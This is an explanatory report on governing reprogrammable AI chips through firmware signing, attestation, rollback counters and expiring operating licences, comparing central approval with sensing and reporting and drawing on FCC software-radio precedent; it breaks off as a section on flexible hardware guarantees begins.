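# Governing reprogrammable AI chips: central approval of firmware compared with sensing and reporting

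## What can be reprogrammed in an AI chip, and two ways to govern it

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The American company NVIDIA leads the market with its graphics processing units (GPUs). Like a phone or a printer, an accelerator depends on firmware, which is low-level software stored with the chip that starts it and controls its functions. The maker can replace this firmware after the chip is sold.

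Governments have become interested in that last property. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Both sets of rules depend on facts that are hard to see from outside a data centre. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, neither exporters nor US officials can reliably tell who holds an AI chip after export. If firmware can be changed after sale, an update could add, tighten or remove limits on the chip's use.

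### Fixed and replaceable parts

Some parts of an AI chip stay as the factory made them: the circuits etched into silicon, a short start-up program in read-only memory (the boot ROM), and a secret number burned into tiny fuses. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how these parts work together in NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU. The secret number is the chip's unique identity key, and only one small security processor on the chip can read it. When the chip powers on, the boot ROM runs first. Each later piece of firmware needs a valid NVIDIA signature to run. This process is called secure boot.

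Almost everything above the boot ROM can be replaced. Part of the H100's firmware comes with the driver, the program the operating system uses to control the GPU. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, which covers a newer machine with eight GPUs, lists new firmware versions for the GPUs' start-up code, a controller that checks signatures, and the switches that link the GPUs. Updating the whole GPU tray takes about eleven minutes.

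Most such updates are routine repairs, but NVIDIA's change log for the same machine has two entries that bear on governance. One update switched off a power-saving mode on the links between GPUs, with a negligible effect on running models and possibly a small one on training them. The maker could therefore alter the training performance of machines that customers already owned. Another update fixed a bug in which a faulty firmware counter could make the GPU driver hang after about 60 days of continuous running. A deliberate limit on how long a chip may run would also start with a counter.

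Updates cannot add circuits, though. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some governance mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers, because they can use security features already in the chip. Others, such as encryption between GPUs, need new chips. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), data travel unencrypted between the GPUs of a Hopper machine (the H100's generation), but the later Blackwell generation can encrypt that traffic.

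The top layer is the workload, which consists of the programs and data that the operator puts on the chip. Secure boot does not check the workload, so the owner of an H100 can train a model without anyone's signature, even though changing the firmware requires NVIDIA's.

CPUs and GPUs have a fixed hardware structure to which a program maps, according to Intel's *FPGA Architecture Overview*. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) instead leaves the factory as a grid of logic blocks and connections, and the user loads configuration data that determine what circuit the grid forms. IEEE's *Field Programmable Gate Array (FPGA)* dates the first commercial one to 1985. The same device can filter network traffic and, a few hours later, compress video. A rule for FPGAs therefore has to cover the configuration file, while a rule for GPUs can at least start from fixed circuits. Some machines contain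 both types of chip. For example, the GPU tray of NVIDIA's B300 machine contains an FPGA, which has its own entry in the list of firmware versions.

### Hashes, signatures, attestation and protected areas

A *hash* is a short number computed from a file of any length. The widely used function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a 64-digit hexadecimal number that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Changing even one letter produces a very different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. So a verifier can check whether a chip holds the right firmware by comparing two hashes instead of the files themselves.

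A *public-key signature* shows who approved a file. It uses two related keys, a secret one for signing and a public one for checking. In a toy example with very small numbers, the maker's public key is the pair 3 and 33, its signing key is 7, and the hash of its new firmware is 4. To sign, the maker raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The chip, which stores only the public key, raises 16 to the 3rd power, gets 4,096, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 4. This equals the hash, so the firmware can load. If someone has altered the firmware and its hash is now 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. Signing the altered version requires the signing key, 7. Anyone can work out that key here because 33 is easy to factor into 3 times 11, but real keys of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, which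 are far too hard to factor. Whoever holds the real signing key can authorise firmware for every chip that stores the matching public key.

*Attestation* combines the two. It is a signed statement by a device about its identity, firmware or state, which a distant party can check. Suppose a regulator in Oslo wants to know whether a GPU in Singapore has unmodified firmware. The regulator sends a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. On the H100, according to Gu and colleagues, the chip derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and signs a report with that key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component or setting. The regulator traces the key's certificate back to NVIDIA, asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been withdrawn, and compares the hashes with reference values that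 NVIDIA publishes. If any hash differs, the GPU is not in the expected state.

This design has two limits. The regulator in Oslo has to trust NVIDIA, which issues both the certificates and the reference values. And *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as covering the software that the hardware measured at launch, so a chip can pass and then be used for a month to train a model that the law forbids.

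A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read. A hospital that rents a GPU from a cloud company can use one to analyse patient scans. The hospital releases the keys that decrypt the scans only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the same order for secret AI models. The cloud company's staff still control the building, the power supply and the operating system, but they see only encrypted traffic.

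Gu and colleagues tested part of this isolation on an H100. They acted as a hostile administrator and tried to read all of the chip's control registers, the small memory cells a computer uses to control a GPU. The share of reads that returned values fell from 7.94% with the protected mode off to 0.02% with it on. That 0.02% amounted to 1,042 fields, which NVIDIA does not document, so the researchers could not say whether they were harmless.

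A regulator could use a TEE to run a meter or a test whose result the operator cannot fake, without exposing the operator's model. But while the hospital worries about a cloud provider snooping on its data, the regulator has to worry about the chip's owner, who keeps it behind a locked door and may have months to work on it with tools. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks among those that NVIDIA's protected mode does not defend against.

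### One resold chip, governed two ways

CNAS describes a reported smuggling case in which someone set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. In a hypothetical case involving one such chip, an American maker sells it lawfully to a Malaysian firm, which resells it six months later to a Chinese laboratory that US rules bar from having it.

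Under **central approval**, a chip runs only what a designated authority has authorised in advance. Before the sale, the maker installs signed firmware that requires an operating licence, a signed digital file that lets that particular chip do a set amount of work. This differs from an export licence, which is legal permission to ship the chip. The Malaysian firm applies for an operating licence, the chip deducts its work from the allowance, and the firm applies again. After the resale, the laboratory can use whatever allowance is left. Then the chip slows down or stops until it receives another licence.

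The authority will refuse a licence if it knows about the resale. If it doesn't, the Malaysian firm can keep applying in its own name and forward the files to China, where they will work because the licence is tied to the chip and the chip cannot detect who owns it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a security module to block any chip that lacks valid firmware or, where required, a valid licence. It therefore added that such mechanisms would need ownership tracking and, in some settings, inspections.

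Under **sensing and reporting**, chips run freely while measurements, records and inspections reveal where they are and what they do. The maker enters the chip's serial number, owner and address in a registry. From time to time, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. The delay gives an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Sensors on the power supply or network cables may also record how heavily the chip is used. After the resale, the replies come back too slowly or stop, which might mean that the chip was smuggled or that a cable broke. An inspector visits and finds an empty slot. The authority then fines the Malaysian firm or cuts it off from further purchases, but the chip still works in China.

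If the authority does nothing, a chip that needs licences eventually stops, while a chip under observation keeps running. This difference also determines who bears the consequences of mistakes. A lost form or a crashed server at the licensing office can halt a lawful business, whereas a false alarm from a location check means someone has to make a phone call or visit the site.

The approaches also have different drawbacks for operators. O'Gara and colleagues point out that rules enforced on the chip could reduce the need to send data to regulators, and would prevent misuse, whereas monitoring only allows it to be detected and punished afterwards. An operator with trade secrets might therefore prefer central approval, while one who fears being switched off in a political dispute would prefer sensing and reporting. Designers can also combine the two, for instance by making a chip shut down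 when it fails a location check. The check then becomes part of a system of central approval, because the chip's operation depends on passing it.

### Three aims and three tests

"Governing chips" covers at least three aims, and they need different tools.

One aim of governing AI chips is to keep them from certain parties, as export controls try to do. For this, the authority has to know where a chip is and who has it, but it hardly matters what the chip computes.

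Limiting what chips are used for is harder. A lawful owner in a permitted country can pass every location check while training a forbidden model or renting the chip to someone who will. A tool that limits use has to measure or constrain what the chip computes. CNAS gives the example of a cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed. The cap would let a buyer run smaller jobs but not join thousands of chips for one large training run.

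The third aim is to prove compliance to a rival state. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs. Neither would let the other sign licences for its military's chips, or trust an operator that might be working with the other's government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for different settings, based on a reading of the published literature. It finds that the records cloud companies already keep for billing are a strong fit for domestic regulation but of little use for a treaty. Counting operations on the chip suits a treaty well, but it still needs research and development before anyone can deploy it. Ansari also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for such a treaty, works with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot shut down their reactors remotely.

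Any mechanism for any of these aims should be judged by what it can enforce, how well it withstands evasion, and who can check the people running it.

*What a mechanism can enforce* depends on whether it can stop a chip or only produces evidence for someone else to act on. A location check by itself only produces evidence. A licence can stop the chip, but a licence that permits a set number of operations applies equally to drug research and weapons design.

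*How it withstands evasion* depends on the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to avoid being caught from those who will spend heavily and do not mind discovery. Tamper-evident hardware may be enough against the first kind, since an inspector can find the traces, but to stop the second kind the hardware itself must resist tampering. Ansari argues that a state laboratory could open and alter individual chips but could not economically do so for thousands, and that the more serious danger from states is a hidden weakness planted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

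*Who can check the people running it* concerns both regulators and chip makers. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device with a built-in way for government agencies to listen. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide adoption, and O'Gara and colleagues expect similar scepticism towards rules built into AI chips. They suggest publishing the design of any such mechanism and having chips reject updates that lack the agreement of several countries. At present, most of the relevant firmware on NVIDIA's H100 is closed, so Gu's team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to infer what parts of the chip do by intercepting messages between them and NVIDIA's software. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a design could help competitors copy it and help attackers get around it.

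## Firmware signing as a form of approval

An H100 runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so its firmware already needs a form of central approval, with a company as the authority. A government that wanted a say over firmware would add to this system.

### From power-on to running firmware

Linux, the open-source operating system, includes a driver for NVIDIA's GPUs. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives the start-up sequence for both Hopper chips and the newer Blackwell ones:

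1. When power reaches the GPU, a small security processor on it starts from the boot ROM, without waiting for the computer's main processor.
2. The driver, which runs on the main processor, waits for the security processor to finish starting. It then sends a message with the location of the next piece of firmware, a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The security processor checks the signature against the key and the hash. If they match, it starts that firmware.
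4. That firmware checks and loads a larger program, which manages the GPU from then on.

The signature uses the same kind of arithmetic as the toy example with 3 and 33, but with a number of about 925 digits in place of 33.

Because the public key arrives with the firmware, the chip needs some fixed way to recognise NVIDIA's key. Otherwise, an attacker could send altered firmware with their own signature and matching public key, and the signature would pass the check. Designers usually store the key, or a hash of it, in ROM or fuses at the factory. The kernel documentation, which is meant for driver developers, does not describe how the chip compares the supplied key with the stored one.

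Some boards also carry out an earlier check. On the H100 NVL, a version of the H100, a separate chip authenticates the GPU's stored firmware before the GPU may start from it, according to an NVIDIA product brief quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024). A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum about Hopper's security processors puts this chip first in the sequence, "if present". Nertney and Mandakolathur say that once firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks any change to it until the next reset.

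### Old versions and leaked keys

A firmware signature does not expire. If NVIDIA signs version 7 of its firmware and later finds a security flaw in it, an owner who wanted to exploit the flaw could reinstall version 7, and secure boot would still accept it.

Rollback protection closes this gap with a counter that only rises, typically a row of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but not restore. Suppose NVIDIA releases version 8 to fix the flaw in version 7, and installing it raises the counter to 8. The chip then can't run version 7. But if the owner of a chip with its counter at 6 never installs version 8, that chip can run version 7 for as long as it works. Petrie makes this point about any flawed release and concludes that makers should test each version thoroughly before signing it.

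Installing an update and raising the counter can also happen at different times. NVIDIA's *Bootloader Ratcheting*, which covers the company's computers for cars, describes a start-up program that checks voltages and temperature before it burns a fuse to raise the counter. If conditions are unsuitable, the computer starts anyway and tries to burn the fuse at the next start-up. A regulator would therefore want evidence of the counter's value as well as the firmware version. Petrie suggests including the value in the chip's attestation report.

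The drawback is that operators cannot go back if the new version has its own bug. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of its protected modes that the company does not support returning from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. An operator might reasonably test such an update on a few machines before installing it on thousands.

Key revocation addresses the risk that someone else may obtain the signing key. A thief with the key could sign new firmware with a high version number, so the counter would not help. The chip has to stop accepting the key itself. In a common design, the factory stores several public keys on the chip, each with its own fuse, and a leaked key is revoked by burning its fuse. The product brief that Petrie quotes lists key revocation among the H100 NVL's features but does not explain how it works. The revocation has to reach the chip, so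 a machine that its owner keeps offline would go on accepting the stolen key. Withdrawing a certificate on NVIDIA's online service warns remote verifiers not to trust a chip's reports, but it does not stop the chip from running.

### Adding a regulator to NVIDIA's approval

NVIDIA decides what firmware the H100 may run, when an old version is no longer accepted and which functions an update changes. Petrie notes that in 2021 the company also limited customers' use of its products for cryptocurrency mining. A chipmaker can therefore already impose rules on use, but it answers for them to its shareholders and customers, and to governments only where a law applies.

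The most direct way to give a regulator control over firmware is to require a second signature, so that the chip loads firmware only if both NVIDIA and the regulator have signed it. Designers could build this check into the boot ROM of future chips, but nobody can change the boot ROM on chips already sold, which accepts NVIDIA's signature alone. For those chips, NVIDIA could issue first-stage firmware that requires the regulator's signature on everything loaded after it, but it could also sign another first stage without that requirement. A second signature on existing chips would therefore bind their owners but not NVIDIA, and the regulator would have to use attestation to look for versions it had never approved. Petrie's own proposal also relies on the chip maker, because it puts the regulator's public key inside firmware that the maker signs. The regulator then signs licences that meter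 use, not the firmware.

The assurance a signature provides depends on how well the firmware was reviewed. Petrie recommends that auditors and researchers with no ties to chip makers examine and attack the design, because a maker may care more about keeping costs low and not disrupting customers than about security. Reviewers would need the source code, which NVIDIA keeps mostly closed. They would also need to build the firmware from that code and compare its hash with the hash of the file NVIDIA plans to release, to check that the chips will receive the same program they reviewed.

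The regulator could attach conditions to its approval, such as a date by which owners must install the update and raise the counter. The approval would also have to cover settings. The Linux kernel documentation describes "knobs" that let software change a GPU's configuration without new firmware. One knob controls the protected computing mode, and another controls the links between GPUs. Two chips with identical firmware can therefore behave differently, and a firmware rule that capped those links would be ineffective if the owner could lift the cap with a knob.

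None of this affects an owner who declines the update, because the old firmware is still validly signed and the counter has not moved. Petrie suggests that governments compel the update by law if they can. If they can't, they could make the update a condition of easier export approval for future purchases, and makers could make it a condition of the warranty.

Security flaws need fixing sooner than a review that takes weeks would allow. At present, researchers report them to the maker. All the findings in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), for example, were disclosed to NVIDIA's product security team. Under a public regime, the regulator would need to be told at the same time. It could let NVIDIA release a fix at once if the fix left the governed parts of the firmware unchanged, which reviewers could confirm in minutes by comparing hashes. A flaw in the governed parts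 is harder to handle. The regulator might sign a provisional fix and require a fully reviewed version within a month, with a higher counter value so that chips would no longer load the provisional one.

### The model is outside the signature

Secure boot does not check the workload, so even a perfect version of this system would approve very little of what matters to a law about AI models. NVIDIA designed its chips to let customers run their own programs. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that even in the protected mode, the aim is for users' existing code to work without changes.

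Firmware can contain a rule about workloads, as the mining limits suggest. The signature helps keep that rule in place, but the chip must still distinguish forbidden workloads from permitted ones using what it can measure. This is difficult because training, running a model and many scientific simulations all rely on multiplying large grids of numbers. Petrie expects his meter to be simpler to build than the mining limits because it would not need to distinguish between types of work.

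A stricter regime could also require signatures on workloads, so that a GPU refused any program a regulator had not approved. Researchers in an AI laboratory change their programs many times a day, and each change produces a new hash, so the regulator would have to approve every new version before it could run. Even an approved program could train very different models depending on the data fed to it. The requirement might better suit a chip that runs one finished product for years, such as the chip in a medical scanner.

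### FPGAs

The division between firmware and workload is different for FPGAs, because users supply the circuit itself. An engineer describes a circuit in a specialised language, and design software works out which logic blocks to use and how to connect them. The result is a configuration file, or *bitstream*. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when powered off and reload the file at each start.

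For example, a small logic block with two inputs, each 0 or 1, uses them to select one of four bits set by the file. If the file stores 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the block outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which makes it an AND gate. If the file stores 0, 1, 1 and 1 instead, the same block outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, which makes it an OR gate. Blocks in modern devices often have six inputs and so 64 stored bits, and the largest devices have more than a million blocks. The file also sets the connections between blocks.

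Many FPGAs can check a signature on the bitstream, but the customer normally controls the key. The check protects the customer, such as a telephone company, from someone who tampers with its equipment. The FPGA's maker sells the device before most of the designs for it exist and may never see them, so its signature on the device's own firmware cannot show that it approved the circuits customers later load.

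One alternative is for a regulator to approve each design. The maker would fuse the regulator's public key into the device, which would load only bitstreams that the regulator had signed. A developer would submit the source design, and a reviewer would rebuild the bitstream, compare hashes and test the circuit. Review would slow development, since an engineer may produce several versions in a day while looking for a fault. Reviewers would also find it difficult to judge what a design is for, because a large array of multipliers could belong to a radar, a video encoder or an AI accelerator. And a developer can build a small general-purpose processor inside the FPGA, as many legitimate developers do. Once approved, the processor could run new software without a new bitstream, so the regulator would know no more about the workload than it does with a GPU that runs signed firmware.

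A regulator could instead approve only a fixed outer layer and leave the designs inside it unreviewed. Amazon Web Services, which rents out FPGAs, already loads its own layer, called the *shell*, and the customer's design occupies the remaining area. The shell manages the connection to the host computer, and the customer cannot replace it. An approved shell could record which customer loaded which file and count the data going in and out, but it could not reveal what the customer's design computes. It could also restrict links between FPGAs, so that nobody could secretly join hundreds of them for one job.

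For rented FPGAs, the outer layer is a better target for approval than customers' designs, because it changes far less often and one company is responsible for it. Approving the outer layer does not constrain someone who buys FPGAs outright and controls the whole configuration file. For those devices, a regulator would have to approve each design, with all the delays that involves, or rely on sensing and reporting.

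### What happened with reprogrammable radios

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has approved software for reprogrammable radio transmitters for more than twenty years. Transmitters need FCC approval because a badly configured one can drown out others. When a transmitter's circuits determined its frequency and power, changing either made it a new device, which needed a new application and a new identification number on its label. Software made these changes possible without touching the circuits, but a maker might still have had to recall radios just to relabel them.

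The FCC's *Software Defined Radios* (2001) created a shorter procedure in which the maker describes the new software and sends test results showing that the radio complies with the rules when running it. The maker may load the software into radios only after the FCC or a designated certification body accepts the change. Software that does not affect transmissions needs no filing, and anyone may install it.

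The FCC settled several questions that a chip regulator would also face. It let only the holder of the original approval apply for a change, so that one company stayed responsible. An outside developer could apply on that company's behalf or get its own identification number and take on the responsibility. The FCC refused to let makers approve their own software while the technology was new. It required tests with each application for a software change, and further tests for radios that could transmit several signals at once.

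The radio regulator decided against routine review of the code because it thought this would be "difficult and time consuming" and might not settle whether a radio complied. It kept the power to demand the code, normally within 14 days. That was sensible for radios because a laboratory can measure what a transmitter emits. A laboratory could also test whether firmware enforces a cap on links between GPUs, but the test would probably miss a secret command that lifts the cap. A chip regulator would therefore have a stronger reason to read the code.

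The FCC let radio makers choose how to block unapproved software. Its rule, *Software defined radios* (eCFR, 2005), lists electronic signatures as one of several options and was still in force in June 2026.

The dispute arose over home Wi-Fi routers. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) reports that some devices in the 5 GHz band interfered with airport weather radar, at least partly because people had modified them to skip a required check for radar signals. In 2014 the FCC ordered makers to secure the software of all devices in its unlicensed 5 GHz category. In guidance that followed, it asked makers how they prevented the installation of "third-party firmware such as DD-WRT", a free replacement for a router's own firmware. The FCC's *Equipment Authorization and Electronic Labeling for Wireless Devices* (2015) proposed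 replacing the rules for software-defined radios with software controls that would apply more broadly.

Thousands of people objected. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued that the firmware supplied with some devices is out of date or insecure, and that the FCC should not discourage people from replacing it (CDT 2015). Julius Knapp, the FCC's head of engineering, replied in a November 2015 post that the FCC had never meant to block all modifications, and announced new guidance limited to changes that would take a device out of compliance with the radio rules. Ronan's *FCC update re: modifications of device software* (2015) reproduces the post.

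The correction did not stop makers from choosing the simpler lock. TP-Link (2016), a large router maker, acknowledged that its changes to meet the 5 GHz rules had prevented customers from installing any third-party firmware, although the rules did not prohibit it. Makers could have locked only the radio limits. One maker of Wi-Fi modules told the FCC that it wrote these limits at the factory into memory that nobody could rewrite.

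In August 2016 the FCC announced a $200,000 settlement with TP-Link over a separate breach. According to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*, several models had a user setting that allowed too much power on certain restricted channels. Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) places the breach in the 2.4 GHz band, while CommLawBlog describes 5 GHz devices. The FCC also used the settlement to repair some of the damage from its 5 GHz rules. TP-Link agreed to work with open-source developers and Wi-Fi chip makers so that customers could install other firmware again. No FCC rule required routers to accept such firmware, as CommLawBlog pointed out, so TP-Link's competitors could still lock theirs completely.

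A rule for AI chips could go wrong in the same way. NVIDIA's firmware is already locked, so the rule would probably harm parts that are still open, such as the Linux driver. A regulator could reduce the risk by naming the components that makers must lock and stating that the rest should stay open.

The FCC's rules later interfered with security fixes. In October 2025 the FCC barred makers from using its simpler procedures to change equipment on its Covered List, which names products it will not authorise on national-security grounds. In December it added foreign-made drones to the list. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) explains that the October rule would have blocked even security fixes for models approved before the listing. The FCC issued a temporary waiver for the drones 30 days after listing them. When it added foreign-made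 routers in March 2026, it issued the waiver on the same day. In May it extended both waivers to at least January 2029 and promised to consider a permanent rule. It listed foreign-made robots and power inverters in July, and the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) again allowed security fixes from the first day. A chip regulator could write this exception into its rules before they took effect, because a 30-day gap would leave data centres running firmware with known flaws that nobody could legally fix.

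## Operating licences that a chip must hold to keep running

Once a chip has loaded signed firmware, its owner can run it for years without further approval. An operating licence expires, so the owner has to keep renewing it to keep using the chip. In January 2024 CNAS compared this to the product licences that unlock commercial software, and described a manufacturer or regulator renewing the key periodically. That same month, a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, called the idea *offline licensing*. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can receive the licence by email and carry it to the machine on a memory stick.

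If the authority relied on sending a stop signal when something went wrong, the owner could block it, because the owner controls what reaches the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that lapses unless someone renews it.

### Licence, meter and cut-off

O'Gara and colleagues, following the RAND report, divide a licensing system into three parts. The licence states how much work the chip may do. A meter counts the work. When the count reaches the limit, a "throttling action" stops or restricts the chip.

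The restriction can be partial. In RAND's version, according to Ansari, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. The owner could still save results and find out what was wrong, but a job with one day left to run would take more than three months. A designer could also restrict only one function, such as memory transfers.

Choosing a meter is harder, because each quantity reveals something different about the chip's work. The first two columns of the table below follow a list that O'Gara and colleagues adapted from RAND.

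| Quantity metered | What it mainly tracks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip has run | Whether it was busy or idle |
| Energy | How heavily the chip was used | What kind of work it did |
| Floating-point operations | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | Whether the work was AI or, say, a climate simulation |
| Integer operations | High-speed matrix multiplication | Any work done in floating point |
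| Memory transfers | Movement of model weights, intermediate results and training data | How much arithmetic followed |
| Transfers between GPUs | Training or running a model across several chips | Work that fits on one chip |
| Transfers over the link to the host computer | Loading data and saving copies of a model | Work that stays on the GPU |

Metering operations would match the law most closely, since the EU's threshold is a number of operations. The meter would have to count both floating-point and integer operations, because otherwise it would miss any work that an operator moved from floating-point to integer arithmetic.

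Petrie's 2024 design counts clock cycles instead. A chip's clock completes more than a billion cycles a second, and every AI chip can count them. The count closely tracks running time, which makes it easy to write rules about. The drawback is that a chip left idle at full clock speed uses up its allowance as fast as a busy one.

The H100 already has counters for operations, data traffic and power, which a licensing system could adapt. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a hostile owner, because NVIDIA built the counters for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. Using several meters at once would help. Petrie suggests that the chip could discard the rest of its licence if their readings disagreed.

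### Petrie's firmware design, step by step

Petrie designed the simplest system that a firmware update might add to chips already sold. Each licence is a small file with a device number, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles and the regulator's signature. After secure boot, the chip does the following:

1. It looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the device number in the licence matches its own.
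3. It checks that the licence number is higher than that of any licence it has already used.
4. It checks that the allowance is reasonable, for example that it isn't negative.
5. It checks the regulator's signature.
6. If every check succeeds, it permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
7. It runs normally while the meter counts down.
8. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

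Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. It would last about 7.7 days at an assumed clock speed of 1.5 GHz (1.5 billion cycles a second), or 11.6 days at 1 GHz. The chip could store several licences so that a long job would not have to stop every week.

A regulator could roughly convert cycles into operations. If a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 1.5 GHz, one licence permits about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, and 37,500 licences permit 10²⁵, the EU's threshold. The regulator could tell from the number of licences a company had used that it had enough computing power for a training run of that size, but not whether it had carried one out.

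Switching the chip off cancels the rest of the current licence. An operator who restarts a machine two days into a licence, perhaps to install new firmware, loses 5.7 days of running time. To preserve the remaining time, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner cannot. Otherwise, an owner could copy the memory while plenty of time remained and restore it later.

A data centre with 100,000 chips running continuously would use about 4.7 million of these licences a year. Petrie expects software to handle most requests, but O'Gara and colleagues list licensing at this scale among the questions that still need research. In 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

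### Reuse, copying and stockpiling

A licence is a file that anyone can copy, so without further protection an owner could load the same licence every week and never need a new one.

The licence number prevents this, provided the chip keeps a reliable record of the numbers it has used. Ordinary flash memory is not reliable enough, because the owner could copy its contents before using a licence and restore them afterwards, erasing the record of that use. Signing the record would not help, because the old copy would also have a valid signature. Petrie therefore prefers a fuse counter like those that stop chips from reverting to old firmware.

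But Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with 100 left would use them up in a little over two years of 7.7-day licences. To keep the chip running continuously for five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, so a refusal to renew would take longer to have any effect.

Petrie's alternative needs no record of old licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs a licence for that request alone. An old licence has the wrong number and fails. The drawback is that the owner must contact the regulator after every restart.

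A single licence could also be copied to run thousands of chips if they had no device number, or one that the owner could change. Each chip's number therefore has to be unique and very hard to alter. A chip that left the factory without a number could generate a random one and store it in secure memory.

Stockpiling is harder to prevent. A licence for a number of cycles has no expiry date, so an owner with ten unused licences could keep a chip running for 77 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before sending more. In *Part II*, the technical volume on flexible guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also consider a secure clock that keeps calendar time. Licences could then expire on a set date whether or not the owner had used them, but the clock would need its own power supply while the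 machine was off.

Licences can also push owners to install firmware updates. Petrie and Aarne would have each licence specify the oldest firmware version it allows, so that a chip running an older version would stop. If licences lasted three months, an owner could put off an update for up to three months. This only works on chips whose firmware already requires licences, so someone still has to ensure that the update adding this requirement is installed.

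### Thousands of locks inside one chip

In the firmware design, one set of checks controls the whole chip, and an owner who gets past them can use the chip without limit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into future chips, each with its own licence check. Each block also does a simple job the chip needs in order to work, such as sending data left or right according to the first digit of an address. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to get around most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

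A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a *nonce*, and the chip collects the nonces from all its blocks. The owner sends them to the authority, which signs a licence for each one. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and subtracts one for every operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's results become useless.

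An owner could reuse an old licence only if a block generated the same nonce again. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, received two licences per block every day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵. The owner also can't collect licences for later use, because each one works only for the current nonce. An idle chip could still build up a large allowance if it stayed switched on and the authority answered every request, so the authority would have to limit how often it replied.

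The blocks would take up little of the chip. Petrie cites a compact signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. He rounds this up to 40,000 for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. They would also take up 0.5% of the chip's area if they were packed as tightly as everything else. Petrie acknowledges that fitting thousands of them among the other circuits could complicate the layout.

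Communication may be a bigger burden. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces per request, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the chip would send 160 kilobytes. That is far too little to leak a large AI model but more than enough to leak an encryption key, and an operator who keeps a data centre off the internet may not like sending out numbers that look random. The authority would also have to sign 20 billion licences a day for the million chips in the example above.

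Petrie would mix several kinds of block on the same chip to guard against a flaw in any one method. Some would use a fuse counter instead of random numbers. Others would use no cryptography. Each of these would store 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows, and a licence would have to give the correct values of 50 of them, chosen at random.

The main design builds the authority's public key into the circuit, so an attacker cannot replace it by changing the firmware. This also means the authority cannot replace the key if someone steals the matching signing key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all.

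None of this can work on chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new circuits to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Older chips would therefore stop being useful for that work 3.7 to 7.9 years after chip makers start adding the circuits.

### Flexible guarantees

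A licence for clock cycles applies equally to every kind of work. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let the hardware apply more detailed rules. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known as davidad, developed the original concept.

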